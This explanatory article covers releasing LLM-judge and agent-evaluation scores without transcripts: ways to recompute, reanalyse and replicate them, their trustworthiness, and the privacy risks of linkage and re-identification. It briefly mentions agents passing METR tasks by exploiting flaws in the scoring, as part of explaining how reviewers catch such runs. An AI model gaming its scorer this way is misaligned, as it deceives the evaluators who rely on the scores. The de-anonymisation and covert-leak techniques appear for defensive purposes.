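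Results for individual agent runs are harder to find. METR normally runs each agent six times on every task and publishes its data and analysis code. The code originated with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method. A separate website, *Autonomy frontier tracker*, refers to a file of per-run results in METR's data.

METR keeps some of its tasks private. Its public data also has only one human completion time per task, although METR calculates most of these times from the successful attempts of people it hired. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis, points out that one time per task is too little information to model the uncertainty in those times. Publishing each person's time under a code would provide the missing information without revealing any task.

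In April 2025, a dataset called *results*, from a group named agent-evals, consisted of twelve encrypted archives, mostly of agent runs on three public tests. The five for GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, were between 109 and 296 megabytes each. Outsiders can't read even the scores without the key, but if they had it, they could presumably see much more than a score table, and could confirm that the files were the ones the group had posted.

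*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* contains recordings, transcripts and judge results for 7,997 replies by voice models, but users have to log in and review its conditions before they can access them. The models were replying to prepared test recordings, so the releaser had no customers to protect.

### Three kinds of check

Recomputation, which Yu and colleagues call statistical reaggregation, catches arithmetic mistakes, lost rows and errors in the analysis code. Han and Kim state that their files are enough to regenerate every number in their paper. Zhu's released script, however, draws different random numbers from those used in the published simulations, so its results should be close but not identical.

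Reanalysis applies another method to the same scores, as Sayyad and colleagues did in their own paper. Their main test found a significant difference between Gemini and the human raters in seven of 48 combinations of a sound defect and a rated quality. That test treats the two sets of ratings as independent, although Gemini and the people rated the same clips. A test that compares the ratings clip by clip left only two significant differences. The second test needs a code identifying each clip, because two detection rates don't show whether Gemini and the raters noticed the defect in the same clips.

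They also chose one of their thresholds, 0.07, after seeing the data. On five of the eight qualities, they found that Gemini's agreement with people came within 0.07 of the people's agreement with one another. With a threshold of 0.05, the count would be three.

Reanalysis can also produce results that the original study didn't report. Sunkavalli reports how consistent each judge is with itself. Nine of the twelve reach a reliability of 0.80 with one reading, and the other three need two. A school that may have to change judges also needs to know how consistent marks are across judges. The published variances are 14,552 between essays and their topics, 4,048 for differences in judges' severity, 3,716 for judges' disagreements about particular essays and topics, and 1,877 for repeated readings. If a mark may come from any of the judges, its reliability is 14,552/24,193, or 0.60. Averaging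 three marks from the same judge raises this only to 0.63, while averaging one mark from each of three judges raises it to 0.82.

METR's agent data has had the same kind of scrutiny. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long a task takes a human when an agent is predicted to succeed at it half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in a setting that constrains the curve fitted to the results. Fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% without changing any score.

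The independent analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, applied a model from educational testing to the public results. Assuming steady exponential growth, it found that time horizons double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. But four growth curves fitted the public scores equally well and led to very different forecasts, so the scores gave little reason to prefer one forecast over another.

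Replication means repeating the study on new transcripts. METR did something close to this when it added 73 tasks to its tests, removed 15, changed 53 and remeasured 14 models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Reanalysing the old scores couldn't have shown how much the results depended on the choice of tasks.

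Researchers can use a score-only dataset for recomputation and reanalysis. To replicate a study, they also need the rubric, the judge's prompt and transcripts of their own. They can use the variances of the old scores to estimate how many tasks, runs and repeats the replication will need.

### What the scores can't show

Without the text, nobody can try a new judge or apply a corrected rubric, as Rodrigues did with saved outputs. People also can't read the cases that look suspicious. In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of the 2,351 comparisons in which each judge had picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may sometimes have chosen the worse answer. Han and Kim can't tell which from the votes and verdicts, but the texts are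 public, so someone could read those 370 or so pairs of answers. If the retailer's judges showed the same pattern, outsiders couldn't read the answers to investigate it.

Readers also can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent deserved them. Transcript C could have received its three 9s for a polite conversation in which the agent refunded the wrong customer. METR's reviewers deal with a similar problem when an agent seems to have passed a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Software and people flag such runs, then several reviewers check them and decide whether to change the score. Someone who has only the final scores can't judge whether those decisions were right.

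### Do such releases deserve trust?

The main argument for publishing scores alone is that many firms would otherwise publish only an average. With 2,000 rows, an outsider can discover that the retailer ignored sessions, dropped failed scorings or mistook repeats for separate conversations. Publishing the rows also commits the retailer to particular numbers, which makes it harder to switch quietly to a more flattering analysis later.

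Scores can also remain available after the judge that gave them becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so having the essays would not be enough to get that model's scores again. Han and Kim say that one reason for releasing the verdicts is that companies may retire their judges.

The objection is that a large, tidy table can make scores look better supported than they are. A firm could leave out its worst conversations before scoring, use a lenient rubric or invent the numbers. Inventing them would not be difficult. Kishore's 7,200 simulated ratings went through the same calculations as real ones, and a dishonest firm could also simulate a table with plausible variances, publish results calculated from it, and have every result confirmed when others repeated the calculations.

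How much the missing text matters depends on what the retailer claims. If it claims that its new judge is two points harsher than the old one, the scores are direct evidence, provided they are genuine and the transcripts weren't hand-picked. If it claims that its agent handles refunds well, even genuine scores, however many there are, show only that a judge rated the agent highly.

If the judge's supplier keeps its own record of what the model returned, checking the scores against that record could make them more credible without publishing the conversations. After their analysis, Han and Kim downloaded all 60,000 responses from the suppliers again, matched them to their requests by the suppliers' identifiers, and found no mismatches. An auditor who did the same for the retailer could detect invented scores, but not conversations that the retailer never sent to the judge.

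An auditor could also read some of the conversations under a confidentiality agreement. The retailer would publish the scores and a hash of each transcript before the auditor chose which ones to read, so it couldn't prepare a favourable selection. If ten of the 200 conversations have clearly wrong scores, an auditor who reads 60 at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one of them. To catch conversations missing from the table, the auditor would also need the retailer's complete list. Restricted access like that offered by Sayyad and colleagues is a weaker safeguard if the company decides who gets access.

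A small public sample of text costs less but gives weaker evidence. With ten random conversations instead of 60, the chance of including at least one wrong score is only 41%. Customers would also have to agree to publication, and those who agree may have had easier conversations. Sayyad and colleagues plan to release their deliberately damaged clips if these pass a final review. Outsiders would then know what is wrong with each clip, so they could test whether another judge detects it. The retailer could similarly run conversations with simulated customers, put known mistakes into some, and publish them in full beside the scores of the real conversations.

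## Privacy and confidentiality when only scores are shared

The retailer's table of 2,000 scores contains no names or messages, but someone who knows a little about a customer may still be able to find that customer's rows, depending on what the other columns contain.

A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or account number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier is a detail that several people share but that narrows down who it could be when combined with other details. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. Linkage means matching these details with another source, such as a social media post or a colleague's memory. Under the guidelines, linkage can identify someone without revealing their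 name if it distinguishes them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

### How a score table can point to a person

Suppose the table shows that one conversation began at 02:14 on 9 March. A man who remembers his wife arguing with the retailer's agent that night can find her rows, and he may learn from the other columns what she wanted. A rare kind of request can also reveal who the customer is. If only one of the 200 conversations is labelled "refund after a death in the family", anyone who knows about the death may recognise them.

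People in small groups can be identifiable even when the data includes no times. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares language models' survey answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey recorded gender, age, managerial role, sector, organisation size and years in the job. About 24% of the employees were men and 33% were managers, so if those traits were independent, there would be about 21 male managers. Splitting them by sector and age would leave some alone in their group. The consent statement mentioned academic reuse of "de-identified aggregated data", but the public dataset has a separate record for each employee. The original researcher has confirmed permission to release the dataset.

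Human reviewers may be easier to recognise than customers. In Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent, reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Colleagues who remember who helped that fortnight would recognise C, and a table of individual scores could show them how strict C was.

An ordinary hash of an account number has the same weakness as an ordinary hash of K-Bench's model names. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try them all in under two minutes. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

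The transcript hashes that an auditor might use have a similar weakness. If a short conversation consists of standard phrases and an order number, someone can generate every likely version and compare their hashes with the shared ones. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each transcript before hashing it and giving the strings only to the auditor.

### The Netflix Prize data

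In October 2006, Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed names, leaving only films, ratings from 1 to 5, and dates. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify their own records reliably, because it had released only a small sample and had altered some of the data.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) reports a test of how much an attacker would need to know to find a subscriber's record. A program was given a few ratings from the record, sometimes with errors, and searched the whole dataset. It scored every record by how closely the ratings and dates matched, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if that record's score beat the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

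| What the attacker knows | Subscribers the program could single out |
|---|---|
| Eight films, two possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
| Two films, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, two possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

When two films weren't enough, they still narrowed the field from nearly half a million subscribers to the equivalent of about eight.

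These percentages apply to an attacker who already has the information, so they don't show how often a real attack would succeed. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, searched for the same people in the Netflix data, and found two. Those two matches were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidates, while the gap for nearly all the other users was no more than two. They identified one person mainly through ratings and the other mainly through dates. One of the Netflix records revealed opinions about political and religious films that the person had not rated publicly.

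The sample was small because IMDb's terms restricted automated collection, and the researchers had no independent confirmation of the two matches. The test therefore shows that such an attack can work, but not what share of subscribers was at risk.

Netflix's alterations offered little protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov also found the records of two acquaintances, who had shown them their original ratings. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed from the original in one record, and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

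### From film ratings to agent scores

The comparison between film ratings and agent scores holds best for the columns shared beside the scores, such as the time and kind of each request. Customers mention these details to other people, as they do the films they watch. Rare values also identify a customer better than common ones, just as an obscure film identified a subscriber better than a blockbuster did.

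It is weaker for the scores themselves. People tell their friends that they loved a film, but the retailer's customers never see the judge's scores, so they can't tell anyone about them. The records are also much shorter. Netflix published an average of 209 ratings per subscriber, while most of the retailer's customers probably have one conversation in the table. If the retailer drew its 200 conversations from 50,000, a row that seems to fit a particular customer could easily belong to someone else.

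The judge's supplier received the conversation and returned the score, so it can match the two for as long as it keeps its records. Those records would help an auditor detect invented scores, but they could also help the supplier identify customers.

Anyone who has a copy of a conversation can also score it with the published judge configuration and look for similar scores in the table. This works better the more repeatable the judge's scores are. They may learn little from the scores of a conversation they already have, but a customer code in the table would reveal more by linking it to the same customer's other conversations.

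### Removing the clues

The retailer can make a row much less revealing without changing its score:

| Column | Retailer's records | Public table |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account 48213377 | Left out |
| Transcript | Conversation 00918264 | T014 |
| Time of conversation | 9 March, 02:14 | January to March |
| Kind of request | Refund after a death in the family | Refund, other |
| Language | Welsh | Left out |
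| Score | 4 | 4 |

Protecting privacy starts with drawing the transcript codes at random, so that nobody can calculate them from the original numbers. The list connecting the codes to the conversations is kept separately and protected. Using new codes for every release makes it harder to combine tables from different releases, but an anchor set needs the same codes each month so that outsiders can follow changes in the judge's scores.

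The next step is to make dates less precise. Analysts don't need dates to calculate repeat variance, and a study of changes over time may need only the month.

The retailer then merges rare categories or leaves them out. Leaving out a category can still reveal its scores if the totals include it. Suppose the average for all 200 conversations is 82.00 out of 100, and the average without the one bereavement refund is 82.21. The missing score is 200 × 82.00 − 199 × 82.21, or about 40. The EDPB warns that aggregate figures can reveal information about individuals in this way.

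A more formal rule, k-anonymity, requires each combination of details an outsider might know to appear in at least k records. With k = 5, at least five customers would share each combination of quarter and kind of request. The retailer has to count customers rather than rows, because each conversation has ten scores, so ten rows could all be about one person.

Even then, if all five customers in a group got the same low score, an outsider who knows that a customer belongs to the group also knows that customer's score. The publisher must also guess in advance which details outsiders might know. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that k-anonymity fails completely on data such as Netflix's, where any film could help identify a subscriber and most subscribers have no close match. The retailer's table suits k-anonymity better if it has only a few descriptive columns and no customer codes.

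Differential privacy doesn't depend on guessing what outsiders know. It adds random noise to published results so that no single customer's data can affect them much. Formally, if two datasets D and D′ differ only in one customer's data, a procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S. The smaller the number ε, the stronger the protection. With ε = 1, replacing one customer's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

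A common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change one customer could cause, divided by ε. If the retailer publishes the average of 200 scores between 0 and 10, one per customer, replacing a customer can change the average by at most 10/200 = 0.05. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 points, which hardly matters. Publishing each score separately with the same guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of 14 points, making the scores useless.

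### How protection distorts the variances

Adding noise or removing unusual rows changes the variation that outsiders want to estimate. In the earlier retailer example, the variance between transcripts was 5 and the repeat variance was 0.5, so one reading had a reliability of 0.91. If the retailer adds independent random noise with a variance of 1 to every score, the repeat variance rises to 1.5 and the reliability falls to 0.77, which makes the judge look much less consistent than it is.

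If the retailer publishes the variance of the noise, analysts can subtract it, but their estimate of the repeat variance will still be less precise. With 200 transcripts and five readings each, and assuming both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, the standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.075.

Adding the same random amount to all of a transcript's scores leaves the repeat variance and the differences between judges unchanged, but raises the variance between transcripts to 6 and the reliability to 0.92. This could suit a release meant only for comparing two judges. The retailer would have to let scores go above 10 or below 0, because cutting them off at the ends of the scale would distort the differences between judges.

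Removing outliers can distort the results more. Suppose 190 transcripts have a repeat variance of 0.2 and another ten, all contested refunds, have a repeat variance of 6.2, so the average is 0.5. If the retailer removes those ten because they are easy to recognise, the average falls to 0.2, and the judge looks more than twice as steady as it is. The table should at least state how many transcripts are missing and why.

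Another option is to publish the repeat variance with differential privacy instead of the rows. Five whole-number scores between 0 and 10 can have a variance of at most 30, so replacing one of 200 transcripts can change the average variance by at most 0.15. With ε = 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.21, which is too much if the true variance is 0.5. With 2,000 transcripts, it would be 0.02. Under this option, though, outsiders couldn't try other analyses, and each further statistic would either weaken the privacy guarantee or need more noise.

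### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in EU law

Under EU law, pseudonymised data can no longer be attributed to a particular person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. Anonymous information doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person, and data protection law doesn't cover it. If the retailer keeps a list connecting its random codes to customers, its table is pseudonymised.

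The main recent ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It sent 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-digit code that only the Board could connect to a name. Some commenters complained that the Board hadn't told them Deloitte might receive their data.

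The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. The data remained personal for the Board, which could identify the authors. They might not be personal for Deloitte, provided it couldn't identify anyone, including by cross-checking with other information. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte could do so, and sent the case back to the lower court.

The Court decided that the duty to tell people which recipients will get their data must be judged from the point of view of the organisation that collects the data. The Board therefore had this duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets them in the same way as the equivalent provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies.

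The ruling also repeats an earlier finding that an examiner's comments on an exam paper relate to the examiner as well as the candidate, because they express the examiner's opinion. By the same reasoning, a table of human scores relates partly to the reviewers who gave them. A model judge has no privacy rights, but its scores can relate to a customer if, for example, the retailer uses them to decide whom to call back.

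When a company publishes a table openly, it has to consider what any likely reader could do with it. Under the EDPB's guidance, those readers can include investigative journalists, friends, rogue employees and criminals, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody will be motivated to identify someone. The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. If that holds for only 199 of the 200 customers, the retailer has to treat the entire table as personal data unless it handles the remaining customer's data separately.

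*New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the three tests the guidance proposes: no unique combination of details singles out a person, nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about the person. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous. The retailer's table could easily fail the first, because ten scores per transcript will often form a unique combination. The table could still be anonymous, depending on whether the unique record, possibly together with other data, leads to an individual. It may not if nobody outside can obtain the scores.

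These guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB invited comments on them until 30 October 2026. A firm also cannot simply copy measures that regulators accept elsewhere. In a letter about search data that Google must share with competitors, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), warned that the proposed measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances.

Companies don't have data protection rights of this kind, because the law protects individuals. To keep their secrets, they rely on contracts and on what the publisher leaves out. A competitor could learn of a planned loan from a row labelled "credit review, shipping company, March", even if the row identifies nobody.

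### Scoring is already a disclosure

Before the retailer publishes anything, it may have sent every conversation to another company for scoring. If it uses two outside judges five times each, it sends each conversation out ten times. The EDPB gives an example of a retailer that sends excerpts from customer records to an agency for analysis on its behalf. The records are personal data for both, because the retailer can identify the customers and the agency works under its instructions. If a firm hires a judge in the same way, replacing names with codes doesn't stop the conversations from being personal data for both companies.

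Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*) faced this problem in a Stanford-approved trial of an agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers. They wanted to know, for instance, how often the agent praised people or pressed them to decide. The 185 participants' conversations contained 17,930 turns, too many to code by hand.

The researchers scanned every turn for direct identifiers and found none. They recognised that the text could still contain indirect clues, such as the names of schools, employers, friends and relatives, so they only paraphrased conversations and kept verbatim transcripts within the research team.

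But two commercial models labelled every turn, and the team sent them the de-identified text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model suppliers. OpenRouter's policy is not to store prompts. The suppliers' terms bar them from training on the data and let them store it only briefly to detect abuse, typically for up to 30 days. These limits help, but the text still left the team's computers, and it could still include the schools and employers that made verbatim quotation too risky.

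A model running on the team's own machines would have avoided the transfer, though it would have had to pass the same accuracy tests. The retailer could also replace names and order numbers with placeholders before scoring. It should do this once, before freezing the text, and use the same placeholder each time a name or number recurs, so that a judge can still check whether the agent looked up the right order.

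The retailer has to keep the frozen transcripts if it wants to score them again next year, but while it has them it can still identify its customers. Deleting them would reduce that risk, but the retailer could no longer re-score them.

### Open scores, excerpts or controlled access

| Access | What outsiders can do | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open scores | Repeat or change the statistical analysis | Readers combine the columns with what they know about a customer |
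| Redacted excerpts | Check some of the judge's decisions | Details in the text identify someone |
| Controlled access | Run a new judge or rubric on the private transcripts | The code or its results carry text out |

Redacting excerpts is harder than protecting a table because indirect identifiers can appear anywhere in free text. Paraphrasing removes more of them, but a judge would then be scoring different text from the frozen transcript. Readers can therefore use paraphrased excerpts to understand what a category means, but not to check an exact score.

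With controlled access, an outside researcher sends a program to the retailer, which runs it on the transcripts inside a protected system and returns only approved results. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB's research guidelines include secure processing environments and confidentiality arrangements among their safeguards. The Single Resolution Board took a simpler approach, giving a limited number of Deloitte's staff access to the comments on a dedicated server. A contract can add to such measures, but the EDPB doesn't regard a contractual ban on identifying people as equivalent to a legal one.

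The judge also has to run inside the protected system, because a researcher's program that calls a commercial model over the internet sends the transcripts outside. Using a downloadable model avoids this, but requiring one means outsiders can't test judges that run only on their supplier's servers.

A dishonest scoring program could leak text from the transcripts by encoding it in the scores. A whole number from 0 to 10 can hold about 3.5 bits of information, so 200 scores can hold about 690 bits. That is enough for 86 ordinary characters, such as a customer's name, address and phone number. The retailer can reduce this risk by having someone read the program before it runs, or by releasing only averages and variances.
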